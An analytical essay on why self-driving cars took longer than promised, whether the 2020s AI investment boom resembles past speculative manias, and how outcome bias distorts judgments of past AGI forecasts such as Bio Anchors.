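California's regulator recorded 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). But Waymo gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second, possibly because it had stopped using freeways for more than two months.

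Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and released the data for others to check. The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. Neither limitation plausibly explains a gap as large as three against 58, but both are reasons not to assume the same result on an unfamiliar mountain road.

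It is less clear whether the service can make money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Waymo drove nearly half of its California miles that quarter without a passenger.

Tesla is far behind. It has run unsupervised taxis in Dallas since April 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In September it began commercial rides in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of how Tesla certified that such a car meets federal standards, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

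### Who was too optimistic

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, bet at even odds in early 2016 that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets, and he lost them all. In 2023 he thought only Phoenix clearly qualified.

His account contradicts the usual story that everyone expected self-driving cars to arrive quickly. Almost everyone he asked in technology and universities thought 50% was too high, and the three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. He found the wild optimism mainly in vague headlines, company valuations and Musk's statements. Even the valuations might have been reasonable. An investor who thinks a company has a 13% chance of being worth a trillion dollars, and will otherwise be worth nothing, should pay $126 billion for it.

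Christiano's conversations may not be representative, because he was looking for people to bet against, and anyone who shared his optimism had no reason to take the other side. The specialists' doubts are still informative, because people who had chosen to work in the field and had a stake in its success should have been more hopeful than outsiders. If his account is typical, a forecaster in 2016 could have avoided the error by asking engineers instead of reading executives' announcements.

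Christiano had given himself a 60% chance of winning his bet in April 2016 and less than 50% by 2018. Looking back, he thinks that 30% to 40% would have been right given what he knew, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. He took the result as a reason to trust sceptics somewhat more, but not much more.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the events she gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time or only 30% of the time. A miss has a 40% chance in the first case and a 70% chance in the second, so one miss raises her probability of being overoptimistic from 50% to 64%. A dozen losing bets on the same event still count as one miss, because they all win or lose together.

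In 2023 Christiano also gave a new median forecast of early 2026, about two and a half years away, for robotaxis in ten of the 50 largest American cities. Waymo passed ten cities later in 2026. The new forecast was off by less than a year, compared with three years for his first, which was also too early.

### How the sceptics did

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Many are of the form "no earlier than" a given year, which can fail only if the event comes early, so they are safer than an executive's promise to deliver by a deadline. Even allowing for this, his record is much better than the executives'. In 2019, for example, when Musk was talking about a million autonomous cars, Brooks predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis at the end of 2020.

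Brooks was less accurate once the technology began to work. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like such a service, eight years ahead of that date. He does not count it as a full success because people help the cars remotely and the cars stop in fewer places than human drivers would.

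In early 2026 he thought Waymo had a good chance of reaching ten cities that year, and it reached 15. He also wrote that Tesla was years away from realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla put its first ones into service eight months later, though on a small scale. His prediction that robotaxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028 still looks safe. InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* reports that Waymo plans to add just over a dozen cities in the coming months.

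This dispute is partly about what counts as driverless. Brooks says people believe that robotaxis need remote help every few miles. The California filings show about one stop for remote assistance every 200 miles (4.9 per 1,000 miles), although that count may not include advice sent to a moving car. By Brooks's standard, no company has yet built what the industry promised, but a passenger who only wants to get home without a driver could reasonably say that it arrived in San Francisco in 2024.

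### Why demonstrations came so much earlier than products

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team for about five years, said in a 2025 interview that he had taken a nearly perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. Waymo did not offer rides widely until about a decade later. Such a ride was possible so early because most driving is easy and a short trip rarely includes the hard parts.

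A short demonstration ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is safe. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers in the cities where it operates have a crash causing serious injury about once in 4.8 million miles. A car that had one every 10,000 miles would be nearly 500 times as dangerous, yet it would complete a 20-mile demonstration without one 499 times out of 500.

To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as those drivers, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash. At that distance, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

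e^(−0.21 × 14.3) ≈ 0.05

Here 0.21 is the human rate per million miles. A hundred test cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need almost three years to complete the test, and a major change to the software would partly restart it. Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have had fewer than one serious crash over that distance, so Tesla's record is still too short to show how well its cars avoid serious crashes.

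Improving reliability also takes longer than early progress suggests. Karpathy calls this a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. If a prototype fails once in 100 miles and a product must fail no more than once in a million, engineers need four more nines, which at Tesla's pace would take seven to ten years. Each nine also makes failures ten times rarer, so engineers have to drive ten times as far to find the same number to learn from.

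Some delays were unrelated to how well the cars drove. Waymo had planned to begin commercial service in London in September 2026 but still had no permit by the middle of that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). General Motors' Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in 2024.

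Operating a fleet also creates problems that don't arise with a single test car. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars reached more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stopped taxis blocked junctions. Brooks also describes how Waymo pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, which an ordinary taxi driver does for free.

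### How closely AI resembles self-driving

In January 2025 Lee wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt a lot like the mood in the self-driving industry in 2018. He had started covering self-driving cars more closely in 2017 because he believed they were about to become a big business, and Waymo's order for up to 62,000 minivans had excited him. InsideEVs reports that Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

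The industries were at different stages, though the mood may have been similar. A year after its minivan announcement, Waymo was still restricting rides to a few hundred approved people, while AI companies were already earning billions of dollars a year when Lee wrote. Whether AI will be similarly delayed depends on why self-driving cars took so long, and some of the causes apply to AI much more than others do.

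A driver makes a long series of quick decisions, and one mistake can kill someone. Most office work is more forgiving. Christiano points out that software engineers can test their code and think again before anyone uses it, so he sees little reason to expect reliability problems to delay automated programming as much as they delayed automated driving. Self-driving cars are a closer comparison for AI that treats patients or controls a power grid, where a mistake may be impossible to undo.

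Waymo has to buy, equip, clean and charge a car for every few passengers it carries at once, whereas an AI company can release a new model to millions of customers in a day. A car also limits the size of the model that drives it. One reader of Christiano's account estimated that giving a Tesla ten times as much computing power would cut its range by about 6%, and that another tenfold increase would cripple it. Much of the progress in language models came from making them larger, but developers of self-driving cars could not rely on ever larger models in the car. This difference is important for short AGI timelines that depend on scaling.

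Driving gives slower feedback than programming because the worst events are rare, but much faster feedback than running a company because a crash is obvious at once and cars record everything that happens around them. In this respect, the history of self-driving cars may be too encouraging a guide to automating the messier kinds of office work.

A language model that is right 99% of the time is already useful to a person who checks its answers, while a taxi that drives well 99% of the time still needs someone behind the wheel. AI companies can therefore earn money and collect data long before their products can work alone. But AGI's breadth makes it harder to reach, because it has to be dependable at nearly all cognitive work, and some kinds of work may need several more nines of reliability after others are finished.

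Waymo took years to open in its first five cities, then tripled that number in one year. Its paid rides grew about tenfold in roughly two years. A technology that takes a long time to become dependable can spread quickly afterwards, and software can spread much faster than cars. Regulators could still slow the spread of software, especially in professions that require a licence.

Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents shows how the comparison with self-driving cars can mislead. He had expected AI agents to need another decade, partly because of his years at Tesla. He was right that demonstrations come well before dependable products, but he could not have known how reliable agents would have to be for programmers, or how reliable developers had already made them.

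The history of self-driving cars is therefore a good reason for forecasters to allow extra time between the first impressive demonstration of an ability and its dependable use without supervision. For driving, the gap was about ten years. It could be much shorter for work that is easy to check and just as long where mistakes are dangerous. This supports Greenblatt's expectation of a substantial gap between completing month-long tasks in a test and automating a research team's work. But the delay was never good evidence, even in 2019, that self-driving cars would fail, and they have since come into service in 15 cities.

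### Driving as a lower bound for AGI

In 2019 Brooks argued that AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars, because an AI with all human abilities could drive. Urmson had just said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far away, and that the experts interviewed in a recent book were wildly optimistic. Their average forecast was 2099, while his own in the same book was 2200.

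If every AGI could drive, then for any given year:

chance of AGI by then ≤ chance of self-driving cars by then

This rules out some combinations of beliefs, but it doesn't determine which belief a forecaster should change. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and self-driving cars only a 10% chance, is contradicting herself. She could lower the first figure, as Brooks recommended, or raise the second, because an AGI could help engineers finish the cars.

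Brooks also relied on a disputed reading of Urmson. A reader cited other interviews from 2018 and 2019, in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a gradual spread over the following 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that the 30 to 50 years referred to cars that can drive anywhere at any time. If Urmson instead meant the time needed to replace the world's cars, his estimate is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive, because AGI could be built long before most of those cars were replaced.

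Urmson was right about the small deployments, as Waymo began fully driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. He was too optimistic about their size, since he had also talked about tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. No company has met the stricter goal of driving anywhere. Waymo has opened in Denver, where snow is common, but it has not yet served the public there for a full winter.

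The argument is also weaker for AGI defined by cognitive work. Evolution made people very good at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may be harder for a machine than work that people find much harder. Christiano thought driving could easily be as hard as engineering or science. AI systems now prove new mathematical theorems while robotaxis still depend on maps and remote helpers, so machines are evidently not learning skills in the order of how hard people find them. An AI could take over most research before any car can drive itself through a blizzard. Brooks's bound still applies to stricter definitions that include physical skills, such as the Metaculus question that requires general robotic ability.

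## Whether the 2020s AI boom has the marks of a speculative mania

In a speculative mania, prices and investment outrun any plausible return because buyers expect prices to keep rising. Investors have put far more money into AI than they ever put into self-driving cars, and in the autumn of 2026 many of them began selling. On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, briefly stood 20% below its recent high (The Irish Times, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026). Technology shares were still falling on 4 December (EconoTimes, *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop*, 2026). If AI has been through a mania, the same excitement may have shortened AGI timelines.

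But overpriced shares and mistaken AGI dates are different errors. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, split the price of a share into two parts:

price = value of expected future profits + bubble

AGI could arrive in 2030 and still ruin the shareholders of AI companies, if competition forced those companies to pass the gains on to customers. It could also be fifty years away while ordinary AI products earned enough to justify today's share prices. Share prices also depend on interest rates. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today to an investor who requires a return of 5% a year, and $51 to one who requires 7%. Such a rise can therefore cut a share price by 17% without any news about AI. An analyst at the bank MUFG told The Irish Times that higher rates were the real problem in November. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026)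 linked an earlier fall to midterm elections in which American voters backed limits on data centres.

Several technologies that changed the world went through manias. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*, Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s was several times larger than the dot-com bubble, relative to the size of the economy. Many investors lost heavily, but Britain kept the railways. The Nasdaq Composite index rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then lost 77% of its value. Adjusted for inflation, it had not regained its peak until 2018, by which time the internet had changed commerce about as much as the optimists had hoped.

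A mania is weak evidence about AGI. If a mania were 50% likely given AGI by 2040 and 60% likely otherwise, discovering one would lower a 40% forecast of AGI by that date to about 36%. A mania could even bring AGI closer, because investors who overpay for AI shares also pay for larger training runs. But manias show that people throughout an industry, including professionals, can believe more than the evidence supports.

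### Which booms end in a crash

Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never had a bubble, because it is hard to find what causes bubbles by studying only bubbles. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely: nobody knows who will profit from the technology, the public can buy shares in "pure plays" (companies that depend almost entirely on it), a good story leads many investors to expect the same thing, and many of those investors are novices. They then tested the theory on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet.

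Their best illustration is electric arc lighting. In Cleveland around 1880, a small circle of wealthy businessmen financed Charles Brush's lighting company and mostly held on to their shares, and no bubble formed. In London, small investors could trade shares in companies using the same system and had two weeks to pay, and there was a bubble in 1882.

AI clearly meets the first three conditions. It is uncertain whether chipmakers, data-centre owners, model developers or their customers will keep most of the profits. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 17% in the second, partly because its own AI answers draw users away from the links that carry advertisements. Anthropic became a pure play when it listed in November. AGI is an unusually powerful story because nobody can set an upper limit on what it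 might earn. The evidence on novices is thinner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic planned to offer shares to the public in Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and parts of Europe, but easy access doesn't show how many novices bought them.

Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if it involved novice investors and a story about the technology, so part of their conclusion follows from their definition. Their conditions also concern share prices, not whether a technology works. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, there was a wave of 127 share offerings by aviation companies, and aeroplanes still went on to transform travel.

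The economist Eugene Fama has long denied that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested his claim by finding every case since 1928 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years.

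| Two-year rise, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash within two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Fama was partly right, because average returns after these rises roughly matched the market's. Some industries kept going up. Even in the 21 that later crashed, prices rose another 30% on average and peaked six months after meeting the test. The sample is also effectively smaller than 40, since four of the cases were technology industries in the late 1990s.

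Crashes were more likely when companies had issued many new shares, prices had risen abruptly, newer firms' shares had risen most, and volatility and the whole market's price-earnings ratio had increased. Sales growth did not help identify which American industries would crash, which weakens investors' argument that AI companies' sales prove their shares are safe.

AI companies have issued a lot of shares, which is one sign of a mania. SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres, raised $86 billion in June. Anthropic raised $91 billion in November, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*, and Alphabet and Meta plan to raise $85 billion and $95 billion. Falling price-earnings ratios are evidence against a mania. HeadTopics' *AI Investment Correction Hits Nvidia, Meta, and Alphabet Amid Valuation Reset* reports that Alphabet's fell from 28 to 15 over a year and Amazon's from 34 to 21. Volatility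 has risen sharply, but much of the increase came during the sell-off, too late to serve as a warning.

The sell-off alone doesn't show whether there was a bubble. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* points out that the Nasdaq fell by more than 10% at least 12 times in the five years before its peak in March 2000, and recovered each time. Bubbles are hard to recognise even in individual shares. Greenwood and Stolborg studied 5,306 shares that boomed and then lost at least half their value, and found that these bubbles did not look obvious beforehand, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. Because the study includes only shares that crashed, it can't be used to estimate how likely a soaring share is to crash.

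Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) proposes a longer pattern, in which each technological revolution begins with an installation period, when speculators pay for new infrastructure and usually cause a crash. A deployment period follows, when businesses in the rest of the economy learn to use it. Perez drew this pattern from five revolutions, beginning with the early factories and canals, so those cases can't also be used to test it. Her scheme doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and it is hard to place AI in it. If AI is a new revolution, a crash may lie ahead, but Perez herself has treated it as part of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, whose crash came in 2000.

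### Whether the investment can pay for itself

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. They plan to spend close to $750 billion over the full year, according to Business Standard. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can no longer pay for this from their own businesses. Together they had $36.4 billion left after running costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were about $45 billion short, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which cites the Financial Times. Microsoft still had cash left over, but it too has begun borrowing for AI. Portfolio.hu's *A Big Tech nem lassít az AI-adatközpontokkal* (2026) describes its $25 billion bond sale.

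How much these investments must earn depends on how long the equipment lasts. To get a 10% yearly return on $750 billion of equipment, the owners need about $300 billion a year after running costs if it wears out in three years, but about $170 billion if it lasts six. In July, Wiblin used a stricter rule of thumb: $600 billion of investment needs about $600 billion of revenue every year. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of more than $200 billion by December. OpenAI has postponed its listing to next year and has not had to publish a prospectus, so its share of that figure is less reliable than Anthropic's.

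Rents for older chips are a good check on how long equipment stays useful. Over the previous decade, a given amount of computation had become about 30% cheaper each year. Yet after the rise that Wiblin reported, rents for 2022 chips were slightly higher than two years earlier, even though the world's supply of computing power was tripling every year. Some chips were still running at full capacity six to eight years after manufacture. If companies had built more than customers wanted, rents should have fallen. However, these figures predate the autumn sell-off, and a shortage can become a glut once the equipment ordered during it arrives.

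Anthropic's prospectus contains the best evidence about demand. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year before. Computing costs fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that investors can exchange for shares, and when its valuation rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

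Anthropic's revenue grew about two and a half times between the first and second quarters, but then rose by just under half in the third, to about $17 billion. Portfolio.hu, citing The Verge, lists computing costs of $17.5 billion alongside that revenue. If both figures cover the same three months, Anthropic's margins fell sharply that quarter. But the cost figure may cover nine months, since Anthropic had spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first six. In that case, computing costs were about half of third-quarter revenue, which would fit the earlier trend.

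Companies are using Anthropic's products, though it is hard to know how much they depend on them. More than half of the Fortune 500 each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, but that is a trivial sum for a company with billions in revenue. Repeat spending is stronger evidence, because customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Some may be following a fashion, but they have had a year to judge whether the products are useful.

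Critics also worry about circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Sales then rise without any new demand from outside. Telephone equipment makers did something similar in the dot-com years by lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Daily Sabah quotes a European Central Bank warning about such links between AI companies. So far, Anthropic seems to have spent little of its funding on its investors' products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that before its listing the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

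Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. It has agreed to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, according to a New York Times count cited by The Indian Express. Some of these agreements are conditional, but if all of them went ahead, they would cost an average of about $81 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came to $68 billion at an annual rate, so it is relying on future growth to pay for them.

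### Expert systems and dot-coms

AI had an investment boom in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems to do some of their specialists' work. One system checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

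Much of this software ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that AI researchers preferred. From 1987, cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work, and sales of Lisp machines collapsed. Expert systems also proved costly to maintain and failed on cases their programmers had not foreseen. Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, hoping to build computers that could reason and converse. It spent several hundred million dollars over the next decade without producing a commercial success.

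| Measure | Expert systems, 1980s | Dot-coms, 1995–2002 | AI, to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Billions of dollars a year by 1988 | About 50,000 new companies, 1998–2002 | $207 billion of investment by four companies in one quarter |
| Evidence of demand | Large savings for some buyers | Few companies made a profit | Anthropic's first operating profit; rapid repeat spending |
| Price of a prominent company | No comparable figure | eToys: about 250 times yearly revenue | Anthropic: about 15 times annualised revenue |
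| Who paid | Companies and governments | Share buyers and venture capitalists, many inexperienced | Rich technology companies, then lenders and share buyers |
| Value of existing equipment | Lisp machines lost out to workstations | Much new fibre-optic cable lay unused | Rents for 2022 chips up 50% in the seven months to July |
| Fall | Lisp-machine market collapsed | Nasdaq down 77% | Nasdaq 100 down about 20% by 25 November |

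Anthropic's shares are expensive, but not by dot-com standards. The online toy shop eToys was worth $7.7 billion in February 2000 on yearly revenue of $30 million. Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion when it listed, then fell below $1 trillion within days. At Alphabet's current price-earnings ratio, yearly revenue of $300 billion and a 25% profit margin would justify the lower value. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow more than fourfold, which is ambitious but would require far less than automating all cognitive work.

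The most useful warning from the 1980s is the Lisp machine, which lost its value when cheaper hardware caught up. Today's AI chips could lose their value too if developers found a method that needed much less computation. That would hurt investors and could bring AGI closer. The 1980s boom also shows that a mania over AI can happen without forecasts of early AGI, since few experts at the time expected human-level AI in the medium term.

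### Whether markets expect AGI soon

If share prices need not depend on AGI, interest rates might be a better guide to what investors expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that markets were not expecting AGI within about 30 years. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either belief should therefore push up real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. A standard model gives:

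real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + s × growth in consumption

If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the real interest rate should rise by eight percentage points when people raise the growth they expect from 2% to 10% a year. A new 2% yearly risk of extinction should add two points. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far too low to reflect either expectation, so Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors saw little chance of AGI or that the market was badly wrong.

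The argument from low interest rates has weaknesses. Someone who expects AGI to take her job but not to make her rich should save more, which would lower rates. A trader who is sure that AGI will come in 2035 and bets against bonds might have to wait years for their prices to fall, and could run out of money first. Few bond traders may have thought seriously about AGI. In that case low rates would reflect inattention, and a forecaster who had studied the subject would have little reason to defer to the market.

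By 25 November 2026 the US government was paying 4.82% to borrow for ten years, more than a percentage point above its rate when Chow and his colleagues wrote. Part of that yield compensates lenders for inflation. AI companies' borrowing could also raise rates, even if none of their lenders believed in AGI. In any case, the increase is too small to suggest that investors expect explosive growth within the decade.

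*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, tested the connection more directly by examining American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, a fall means that investors came to expect slower growth or saw less chance of an extreme outcome, whether extinction or enormous wealth. If each release had convinced them that AGI was closer, yields should have risen. But bond prices respond only to surprises, so an impressive model could lower yields if investors had expected a better one. The study also covered few releases, and other economic news in the same weeks could have moved yields.

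Stock analysts have apparently thought very little about AGI. *How I hope the EA community will respond* (2025) says its author read every analyst's report on AI that he or she could find and never saw AGI treated as a serious consideration. Analysts were valuing AI as an extension of ordinary software, which Anthropic's prospectus has since made harder to do. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the prospectus warns that rivals will beat the company otherwise.

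### What a crash would mean for AGI dates

The same critic argued that a crash would strongly suggest that optimism about AI had been misplaced. That conflicts with the critic's own finding about analysts, because if investors were never betting on AGI, their losses would mostly show that they had overestimated sales of ordinary software. The essay also claimed that generative AI could do little of practical value for businesses, which Anthropic's accounts now make very hard to believe.

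The cause of a crash would matter more than its size. If customers cancelled subscriptions because AI agents kept failing at real work, forecasters should lengthen their timelines. If lenders demanded higher interest, forecasters would learn almost nothing about AI's abilities, though they would have to allow for slower investment. If spending on the largest training runs stopped growing for three years, algorithms might still improve threefold each year, and computation might get cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed in 2020. Effective compute would then grow about fourfold a year instead of twelvefold, and AGI would arrive roughly 16 months later, which is close to the delay of a year or two that Alexander expected. A deep cut in spending would delay AGI further, because researchers also need chips for experiments.

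Heavy investment, large share issues and an exciting story would accompany a sound boom as well as a mania, so we can't use them to tell the two apart, and falling prices don't help either. Rents for old chips, repeat spending and profit margins are more informative, because they would be hard to sustain without real demand. The latest figures for all three support real demand, except for the doubtful report on Anthropic's third-quarter costs. They are evidence that today's AI is useful, but only indirect evidence that AGI is near.

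The timing of the forecasts is better evidence on whether market excitement shortened AGI timelines. If it did, forecast dates should have moved earlier when technology shares rose and later when they fell. In spring 2022 the Metaculus date moved more than ten years earlier while the Nasdaq was heading for its worst year since 2008. In 2025 most of the well-known forecasters who changed their dates moved them later, although AI shares rose. In November 2026, the month the Nasdaq 100 touched a bear market, Lifland moved his date sharply earlier. The researchers surveyed by Grace's team may be an exception, because they shortened their timelines in 2023, when technology shares were recovering.

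## Outcome bias in judging past forecasts

Outcome bias is judging a decision or forecast by how things turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. For example, an investor who sold her AI shares in October 2026 looked shrewd by December, even if she sold them only to pay for a new kitchen. People who call the long timelines of 2020 foolish because AI has since improved quickly may be making this mistake.

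In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

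The students might have suspected that a doctor knew more than the description included, so a later experiment used a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

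Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more likely all along once you know it happened. In Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, students read an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Across 24 comparisons, learning of an outcome always raised its judged probability, by 11 percentage points on average. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

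Concluding from fast AI progress that Cotra reasoned badly in 2020 is an example of outcome bias. This differs from hindsight bias, which would be thinking that anyone could have predicted that progress in 2020.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a forecaster. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. This matters less for Cotra, who published 169 pages of reasoning that anyone can check, than for a forecaster who gives a date without reasons and leaves readers little to judge by except the result.

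### Grading old forecasts by new ones

AGI has not arrived, so nobody yet knows how far off the dates given in 2020 were. Critics compare them with newer forecasts instead. In his 2026 review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the Bio Anchors forecast was about twenty years too late. He was comparing it with the dates then under discussion, most of which he thought ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

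Judging Cotra's median of 2050 against newer forecasts exaggerates her error if those forecasts are too early. If AGI arrives in 2045, her median will have been five years late and a 2026 forecast of 2033 will have been twelve years early, so critics who used the newer forecast to judge hers will have faulted the more accurate one.

Agreement among the newer forecasters is only limited reassurance, because they influence one another. Cotra has said that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers with similar hands-on experience. That may be sensible, but it means her newer dates are not an independent check on her old ones.

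### The dispute over Bio Anchors

Alexander thinks Cotra's method was sound and that one bad input, the rate of algorithmic progress, ruined the result. Cotra had warned readers that she had researched this input least. Alexander's view is too generous, given Crox's second change to the model.

She could not easily have known how wrong it was. The studies she considered found that the computation needed for a fixed task halved every 16 months for image classifiers, every 13 months for a type of mathematical optimisation, and every 13 to 36 months across six other fields. Even halving every 13 months is an improvement of only about 90% a year, compared with the roughly 200% measured later, which means halving every seven or eight months. There were hints of faster gains in some language and game-playing systems, but the other evidence available in 2020 pointed to a rate less than half the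 later one.

She did know that the input was uncertain and that an error in it would compound every year. Hobbhahn's complaint that she should have used a range instead of a single rate therefore doesn't depend on hindsight.

A critic of Alexander's review replied that the method itself was the problem. Most of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary anchor took place in the brains of nematodes, which are tiny worms. The critic thought the amount of this computation obviously had no bearing on how hard AGI is to build, and that including it showed that the process behind the estimates was disconnected from reality.

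Alexander said that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The critic compared this to defending an economist who gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and a 10% chance to the arrival of helpful aliens. The extremes might cancel out, but nobody would trust the rest of the economist's forecast.

Anyone could have made the nematode objection in 2020, so it is a fair criticism of Cotra's reasoning. But it doesn't explain why her date was late. According to Alexander, keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that works on tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result.

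The critic also argued that letting models think for longer before answering was the kind of new development Yudkowsky had expected. Alexander considered it too small to count as one. Either way, it became important only in 2024, and Cotra could hardly have put a number on it in 2020. The critic concluded that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad and Yudkowsky's much better. Judging the forecasts this way is outcome bias, and the outcome is not yet known.

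Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, called his own critique of Bio Anchors "clearly-correct-in-retrospect". Later progress supports his claim that Cotra's dates were too late. It does little to support his claim that her method was uninformative, because a forecast's accuracy depends on luck as well as method. Readers have to judge that claim on its arguments, which are no stronger or weaker now than in 2021.

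One defender, replying to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, thought Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she had left out AI's ability to speed up AI research. That omission can't explain much of the surprise so far, since Alexander wrote in February 2026 that such effects had barely begun. The defender also said that Open Philanthropy "looks great in retrospect" for preparing for AGI within two decades when most people thought it was far away. That decision can be defended without hindsight, because even a 10% chance of something so important was a good reason to prepare, whether or not AI later stalled.

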